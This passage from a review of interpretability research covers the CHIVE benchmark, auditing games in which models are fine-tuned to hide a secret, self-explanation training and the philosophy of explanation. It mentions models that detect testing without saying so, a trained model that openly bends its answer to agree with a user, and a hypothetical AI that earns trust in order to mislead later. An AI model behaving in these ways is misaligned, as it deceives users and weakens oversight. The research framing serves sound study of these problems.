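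It also tests only tools that read activations without changing them. The researchers did not let the observer edit the prompt, because that would reveal the correct answer, and editing the activations would nearly do the same. The results therefore don't count against methods that intervene inside the network. The restriction also leaves the highest achievable score unknown, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running them.

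### Why the same tools do well in auditing games

The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers fine-tune a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and an auditor tries to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the auditor can often succeed by looking for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation.

That strategy doesn't help with the `randomNum` error, because the words "max" and "min" are already in the prompt and the difficulty is telling which part of the prompt caused the error. Success in an auditing game is good evidence that a tool can detect hidden content, but weak evidence that it can identify causes.

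### Why the two studies disagree

Mayne and colleagues tested models' explanations of themselves, while the main CHIVE experiment tested tools that read activations. That difference can't fully account for the opposite results, because Karvonen and colleagues also gave observers the models' own explanations of their surprising behaviour, and these didn't help. The researchers then trained the models to write explanations like the agent's. This helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong.

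The tasks probably matter more. A model that assesses patients is likely to apply similar reasoning to two patients who differ only in age, so its explanation for one helps predict its assessment of the other. CHIVE selects for unexpected behaviour, which an ordinary rationale is least likely to help predict. One model, asked to choose two television shows from a list of 14, picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its reasoning, it cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

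The difference may also be partly due to the observers. Mayne and colleagues note that their observers were not the most capable models available, and that stronger ones might predict better without an explanation. Their results are good evidence that self-explanations help observers predict routine decisions. But people often ask for an explanation because an answer surprised them, and the CHIVE results are more relevant to those cases.

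### Standing in for questions nobody can check

We can find out what happens when we rename two parameters by renaming them and running the model, without an interpretability tool. Karvonen and colleagues argue that such tests are still useful as a proxy for questions that no experiment can settle. For instance, developers want to know whether a model behaved well only because it detected, without saying so, that it was being tested. There may be no edit that prevents this detection and changes nothing else. We have less reason to trust a tool's answer to such a question if the tool can't explain behaviour in cases where we can check the answer.

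Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on how similar the two kinds of question are. An unspoken suspicion resembles the secret word in an auditing game, because it may be active inside the model without appearing in the conversation. A tool could be good at detecting the suspicion and still fail on CHIVE. But detecting it wouldn't show that it changed the model's behaviour, and the tools failed to provide this kind of causal link.

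Another defence of the tools is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for researchers to test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The autoencoder doesn't seem to have been necessary for finding these hypotheses, though four cases are too few to settle the matter.

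### Training models to report what influenced them

Researchers can also use the results of counterfactual experiments to train models to give better explanations. Most studies put a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", then remove it and check whether the model's answer changes.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning, before they answer, that lets a second model correctly predict their answers to changed questions. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. The trained model reasoned that it was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that it wasn't.

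The training raised the score by 35 points for planted hints but by only 2 points for more general changes, such as asking the same question about different things. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the score for hints combines the rate of detecting hints that mattered with the rate of correctly ruling out those that didn't, while the other score is accuracy. Even so, the benefits seem narrow, since training on one kind of change didn't help with the other, and training hardly improved the score for hints that argued against an answer.

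A user may read only a model's final answer, not its reasoning. In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested whether models' final answers correctly disclose what influenced them. They count a user's suggestion as influential if the model gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present, but in at most one of four runs without it. They count it as not influential if the model still gives that answer in at least three of those four runs.

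Eleven frontier models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on influential and non-influential information) of 0.50 to 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Training four open models on statements that correctly reported what had influenced their answers raised their scores from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a rule that reports an influence whenever the answer matches the suggestion scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule does well because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. The trained models could also tell which suggestions had influenced the answer when every answer matched the suggestion, which is better evidence because the rule is useless there. Training a model only on users' suggestions made it worse at reporting the influence of other sources, such as retrieved documents.

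Karvonen and colleagues used more varied training data: roughly 37,000 claims for one model and 40,000 for another, about how edits affect each model's own behaviour. Both models became much better at judging new claims, including claims about conversations from a different source. They also improved on planted hints, which their training hadn't targeted. The training generalised much more broadly than Hase and Potts found. On the new claims, however, the trained models only matched Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations without special training.

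### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour, so labels collected before training may no longer be correct. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's predictions can follow such changes without new labels. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to predict how its answers would change if a hint or other cue were removed, while penalising changes in its ordinary answers.

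Its behaviour still changed somewhat. When the old and new behaviour differed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the predictions fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues think the labels need to stay close enough to what the model currently does, but one of their experiments suggests other factors matter too.

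The labels can come from a different model. The researchers replaced all of Qwen's labels with a Llama model's, which matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases. Qwen's predictions still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer can't get from the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) test for this in *Looking Inward*. They train one model to predict its own behaviour, train a second model on the same examples to predict the first model's behaviour, and compare their accuracy on new questions. If the first model does better, it probably has information that the examples don't contain.

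Here are the results of several such comparisons:

| Study | What the models predicted | Model predicting itself | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Simple properties of Llama 70B's output, such as its second letter | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether Llama 70B would give in to a user | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | How Qwen3-8B's answer would change without a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
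| Karvonen and colleagues | Effects of edits on Qwen3-8B | No advantage | No disadvantage |

In the first two comparisons, the other model was GPT-4o, which was more capable than Llama 70B. When Binder and colleagues reversed the first test, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior better than Llama 70B predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%). The advantage in self-prediction therefore can't be due to one model being better at the task.

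The result for hints comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They also trained models to predict what Qwen would output after an edit to its activations, and Qwen again did better than Llama (64% against 54%). Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for either model using versions of the same two small models, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that a model needs more training before privileged access appears on a wide range of tasks.

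Another possible reason is the length of the responses. Binder and colleagues propose that a model predicts its own behavior by internally working out its answer to the original question and then reporting a property of that answer. This is feasible when the answer is a single letter, as in the hint experiment, but much harder when it is long, and their models failed to predict properties of their own film reviews. Many CHIVE claims are about how often something happens across 30 long responses. However, this doesn't obviously explain why Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would give in to a user.

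To predict what Qwen would answer without a hint, Qwen can simply answer the question, while Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. Qwen may therefore have a clear advantage over Llama even without any special information about what causes its answers.

In a similar test, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful to observers in all five families they tested, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with those from other models. Any capable model that saw the question and gave the same answer could therefore have supplied most of what helped the observers.

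## When a correct prediction falls short of an explanation

In the CHIVE experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted fairly well how edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour, although it had read only the conversation. Whether it could also explain that behaviour depends on what we count as an explanation. According to one influential theory in philosophy, explaining something consists largely of making correct counterfactual predictions about it.

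### What-if questions

The theory is known as interventionism, and its best-known statement is the philosopher James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003). Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, had already proposed that an explanation should show how the outcome would change if the conditions behind it changed. We can set out the argument in four steps, using definitions and examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*:

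1. An explanation has to cite something relevant to the outcome. If a man takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant, the pills don't explain why.
2. Something is relevant if an intervention on it would change the outcome. The intervention must affect the outcome only through the thing it changes. If the man stopped taking the pills, he still wouldn't get pregnant.
3. An explanation therefore needs a rule that connects cause and outcome. Given the actual value of the cause, the rule must yield the actual outcome. Given other values, it must yield the outcome that an intervention would really produce.
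4. Such a rule answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different, so to explain an outcome is to answer these questions about it.

By this reasoning, a surrogate that correctly predicts the results of interventions on a neural network is a rule of this kind, so it explains the outputs it predicts. Méloux and colleagues hold a similar view. Citing Woodward, they consider an explanation useful to the extent that it supports prediction and manipulation.

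A rule can explain something without holding for every change. The rule that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far we stretch it fails if we stretch the spring until it breaks, but it still explains the spring's behaviour within its range. A gradient can explain a network's response to small changes in the same limited way. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that an explanation is deeper if its rule holds over a wider range of changes to the very thing we want to explain. On this view, a rule about one zebra photo that holds under many kinds of edits gives a deeper explanation than a rule that fits a thousand photos but fails when we edit one.

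The argument is weakest at its fourth step. The first three steps show that an explanation has to answer what-if questions, but not that every set of correct answers is an explanation.

### A table of every result

Suppose a small network has ten filters. We switch off every possible set of them, record the zebra logit each time, and write the results in a table with 1,024 rows. The table predicts every ablation result correctly. We could even replace the network itself with a table, since any finite function can be written as a list of inputs and outputs, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes.

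If explaining only means answering what-if questions, no explanation of the ablations could be better than this table. In a related objection, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* that early versions of interventionism give us no reason to prefer a high-level explanation to one full of physical detail, because the detailed one answers at least as many questions.

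One reply is that an explanation has to compress the results. Suppose every row of the table fits a sum of a constant and one score per filter. Then 11 numbers replace 1,024 and show which filters matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, link understanding to compression in this way but accept that compression isn't enough. A zip file is shorter than the original text, but looking at it doesn't help anyone understand the text. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) answers that even a zip file depends on some structure in the text, so we should ask which structure a compression has captured. A zip program mostly exploits repeated strings of characters, whatever the text is about. This answer is reasonable, but it means we can't judge an explanation by its length alone.

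Another reply is that an explanation should cover new changes. The table has no row for a filter turned down by half, while the sum at least suggests an answer. Hitchcock and Woodward discuss an altered version of Galileo's law of falling bodies, which gives the right result for a few chosen heights and the wrong one for all heights in between. They compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day, and conclude that it explains nothing. They suggest that a rule should hold for all small changes around the actual value. This is a good argument against a table compiled from a sample of experiments, but a weaker one against the complete table, which has no gaps within its range.

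The table is also too long for a person to take in. Méloux and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate a model only if it has no more than a handful of interacting parts. Shah and colleagues' sum for the ResNet-50 is also too long to take in whole, with 22,720 scores, but the scores don't interact, so a user can look up the largest few and ignore the rest. If human limits matter, whether something is an explanation depends partly on who reads it.

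A full record of a model's computation also falls short of an explanation. Shah and colleagues call such a record correct but not satisfying, and the Stanford AI Lab makes a similar complaint. People want to know, for example, whether a model treats all groups fairly, and they can't learn that from a list of multiplications.

The demands for compression and coverage of new changes support each other, because a short rule that fits many results is more likely to fit the next one. An interventionist can accept both without giving up the theory. In a prediction task, meeting them means limiting the surrogate's form and requiring it to answer questions about new changes.

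### Two copies of a photo

Datamodels predict badly when either of two training photos is enough to teach the network what it needs, as two copies of the same photo might be. This is overdetermination, where several causes are each enough for an outcome, so removing any one of them makes no difference.

This looks like a problem for the second step of the argument, since neither photo seems relevant. An interventionist can reply that photo A matters once photo B is gone, so we can see A's role by considering all the possible removals. But then the explanation is that either photo is enough, and we can't express that by giving each photo one number.

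Shapley values do give each photo one number. Whichever photo is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and each comes first in half the orders, so each gets ½. Now compare a case where the network needs both photos:

| | Either photo is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output without A | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in output without B | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in output without both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each photo | ½ | ½ |

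The Shapley values are the same in both columns, although removing A has no effect in one and destroys the output in the other. Like a SHAP score, a Shapley value is an average, so it need not match the effect of any single removal. Here it is the expected effect of adding A when B is equally likely to be present or absent.

Ghorbani and Zou applied this idea to training data in *Data Shapley* (2019). If $V(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on the examples in $S$, the value of example $i$ in a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples is

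$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} .$$

The formula averages the improvement from adding the example, first over all subsets of the same size and then over sizes. It is meant for valuing data, and for that purpose ½ each is sensible. If two photographers supplied A and B and the developer has one fee to divide, it would be absurd to pay them nothing because neither photo was necessary. Oddly, though, if the owner of B submits a second copy, each of the three photos is worth ⅓, so the owner's share rises from ½ to ⅔ even though the network is no better.

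Credit can also be all-or-nothing. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, study this kind of credit for documents that a language model can consult when it answers. Roughly, when the system doesn't credit a document, its answer and list of credits must be close to what they would have been without that document. Suppose documents A and B each suffice for an answer. With only B, the system has to credit B, because the answer depends on it. With both, it may credit just one of them, but it can't leave out both. This resembles academic practice, where citing one of two equivalent sources is usually enough. But the choice between A and B is arbitrary, so the credit doesn't show that the cited document contributed more than the other.

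Dividing credit and predicting effects are different tasks, and a method can be good at one but bad at the other. Under CATT, for example, a method should find all 50 documents that teach a fact, even if removing any one of them would change nothing.

Overdetermination also occurs inside networks. Méloux and colleagues describe the hydra effect, which McGrath and colleagues found in 2023. Ablating components that had seemed causally important didn't change a model's behaviour, because other pathways led to the same result. So when ablating a component has no effect, that doesn't show the component played no part in the behaviour.

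Sometimes one cause produces an effect that another would have produced in its absence. Philosophers often use the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Billy's rock breaks it, and Suzy's rock arrives a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Billy's throw, but we still say that Billy broke it. Similarly, a network could have a backup component that becomes active only when the main one is off. If we only switch off components and record the final output, we can't tell this case from one where both components are normally active. To distinguish them, we have to look at the activations during an ordinary run.

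### Patterns in untrained networks

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so a method for revealing what networks have learned should find nothing in it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using maps that highlight the most important pixels. According to Méloux and colleagues' summary, the maps can still look plausible after the weights are randomised. Some methods passed the test, including the plain gradient. A map that fails may mostly trace the outlines in the photo, which look meaningful to a person whether or not the network uses them.

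Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT. They gave the model random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the activations for each sentence. A simple classifier trained on these averages predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative better than chance, so the activations contained information about sentiment. That is not very surprising, because positive and negative reviews use different words, and a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. Concluding that the network had learned to recognise sentiment would be a mistake.

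They propose a control for this mistake. We apply the method to $B$ networks with random weights and count how many, $k$, score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

In a test with 1,000 sentences and 20 random networks, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than random guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. The middle layers did significantly better than the random networks at predicting parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The sentiment result is only weak evidence that the trained layers have no advantage, because with 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer can pass the usual threshold of 0.05 only by beating all of them. The later layers also showed a growing advantage on sentiment, which a larger test might have confirmed.

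The control is useful for claims about what a network has learned, but a counterfactual prediction about an untrained network can still be correct. Suppose we predict that switching off one of its filters will lower the zebra logit by 2, and it does. We may even have explained that output, but we haven't found a way of recognising zebras, because the untrained network doesn't have one.

### Questions with a single answer

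Méloux and colleagues trace many of these failures to a common cause, which they call non-identifiability. A question is identifiable if the possible evidence singles out one answer. Many questions about networks are not, because several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. (The impossibility theorem for feature attribution describes the reverse problem, where two different models have the same scores.)

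Suppose a network has two pathways, P and Q, each of which can recognise zebras without the other. Researchers often look for a circuit, meaning a small part of the network that can do a task when everything else is turned off. Both P and Q pass this test. A team that finds P first might report that it has located the zebra mechanism, and a team that finds Q could claim the same with equally good evidence.

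Once we fix the network, the inputs, the component, the value we replace it with and the output we measure, an intervention has exactly one result, and anyone who repeats the experiment will get it. But a large effect doesn't establish that the component contains the mechanism, because the same result is compatible with other explanations. Joshi and colleagues make this distinction for a language model that refuses harmful requests. If changing the activations in one layer makes the model refuse more often, we know that the change affects refusals under the conditions tested, but not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the change would work against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

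The same distinction applies to other methods:

| Question with one answer | Related claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|
| How much does the zebra logit fall if we set this filter to zero on these photos? | The network detects stripes in this filter |
| For what share of zebra photos is the derivative along this CAV positive? | This CAV is the network's concept of stripes |
| How does the output change if we retrain without this photo and keep all the random choices the same? | The network learned about stripes from this photo |

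Further experiments can rule out some of the competing explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. We can't tell them apart by looking or weighing, but we can with a magnet. For the two pathways, we could switch off P alone, Q alone and then both. The only explanation that fits all the results is that either pathway is enough on its own. The two teams disagreed because both assumed the mechanism was in one place. A large network, however, has far too many combinations of components to test them all, so some ambiguity is likely to remain.

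### Changes the network never meets

An intervention can also give a correct and repeatable result that misleads us, because it puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. In an example from Hitchcock and Woodward, a rule relates a plant's height to the amount of water it gets, and someone waters the plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it. Using the hose isn't a proper intervention on the amount of water, because the damage also affects the plant's height. The result therefore doesn't refute the rule.

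Placing a grey square on a zebra's flank has the same defect. The square hides the stripes, but it also adds four sharp edges and a patch of uniform colour. If the logit falls by 4, we know the exact effect of the square but not how much of it comes from hiding the stripes, since the edges may account for part of the fall. Setting a filter to zero similarly produces the unfamiliar activations that Shah and colleagues warned about.

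We could instead replace the filter's activations with their average over many photos, or with the activations from another photo. The choice can matter a great deal. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for finding circuits in language models. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The score measured how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's, with 0 being perfect. For the small model GPT-2, one method scored 0.29 when it used average values and 0.03 when it used values from an altered sentence. Random circuits scored 0.75.

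This result doesn't prove that values from altered sentences are better in general, because the test itself used such values to replace everything outside the circuit. The method did best when it predicted the kind of intervention used in the test. On a set of difficult science questions for a larger model, the two versions scored almost the same, 0.20 and 0.18.

Even when each value in a state comes from a real input, the combination may be one that no input would produce. An intervention can also change the output in the expected direction by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Makelov and colleagues in which replacing only part of a layer's activations had this effect. A researcher could correctly predict that the replacement would change the answer and still be wrong about how the network usually arrives at its answer.

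The value of such a result depends on what we want to use it for. Someone protecting a classifier from attack should care about strange inputs, because an attacker can create them, but explaining why a classifier recognises ordinary zebras requires changes that resemble the differences between ordinary photos. Hitchcock and Woodward's idea of depth suggests also checking whether a filter's effect stays about the same when we replace its activations with zeros, averages or values from other photos. If it does, the effect probably doesn't come from the peculiarities of one kind of replacement.

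### The search for the true algorithm

Some researchers would say that counterfactual prediction is the wrong goal. A clinical trial can show that a drug speeds recovery without showing how the drug works. The new mechanists, a school of philosophers described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that an explanation has to describe the parts that produce an outcome and how they work together. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets a similar aim for research on language models, and contrasts it with merely observing patterns of inputs and outputs.

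Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this aim in detail. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens in the network's layers. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network that correctly adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both descriptions predict every output, so we can't tell which is right by changing the input and checking the output.

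We can choose between the explanations by changing the network's internal state. We run it on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activation that we think stores the first sum, 4 + 5 = 9. Then we run it on 1, 3 and 5, and replace that activation with the recorded one. The output should be 9 + 5 = 14 if we were right, or 1 + 11 = 12 if the activation instead stores the sum of the last two numbers.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that there is a true algorithm to find, adapting a well-known defence of scientific theories. Trained networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen. This would be a miracle if they hadn't picked up real structure in the data, so they must contain something worth extracting. And if an explanation predicts a network's activations in one layer after another, and those activations play the expected role when we intervene on them, it would be another miracle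 if the explanation were far from the truth.

This second part works only if false explanations rarely pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. In exhaustive studies of toy networks, several incompatible explanations passed, sometimes even when the weights were random. Sutter and colleagues also proved in 2025 that existing methods for matching networks to algorithms can, in general, find a match in a random network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the tests researchers run may be much too weak to support the conclusion.

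Their strongest argument is that an explanation based on behaviour alone may not justify trust in a system. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so such an explanation has to leave some out or treat different ones alike, and it may fail on the unusual inputs that matter most. The system may also be working against us. Suppose an AI has given a user ten good stock tips and now recommends an eleventh. If it is trying to win the user's confidence to mislead them later, its record is no reassurance, and the user needs to know why it made the recommendation.

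An interventionist can accept this argument. The adding network shows that a claim about the true algorithm also implies counterfactual predictions, about internal states as well as outputs, and we test the claim by checking those predictions. So the mechanists are right that predicting outputs is not enough, but their own standard is still predictive.

The remaining disagreement is about whether only one description is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a trained network has a unique ideal explanation, although they accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on how much precision that person needs. Méloux and colleagues hold that there is no single correct explanation, but that once someone has fixed the questions, the permitted form and the measure of error, which explanation does best is an objective matter. Suppose the adding network stores 8.98 where the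 algorithm has 9. "It adds the first two numbers" is a good explanation for someone who only needs answers to the nearest whole number, but someone who needs to know why the answers are slightly too low needs a different one.
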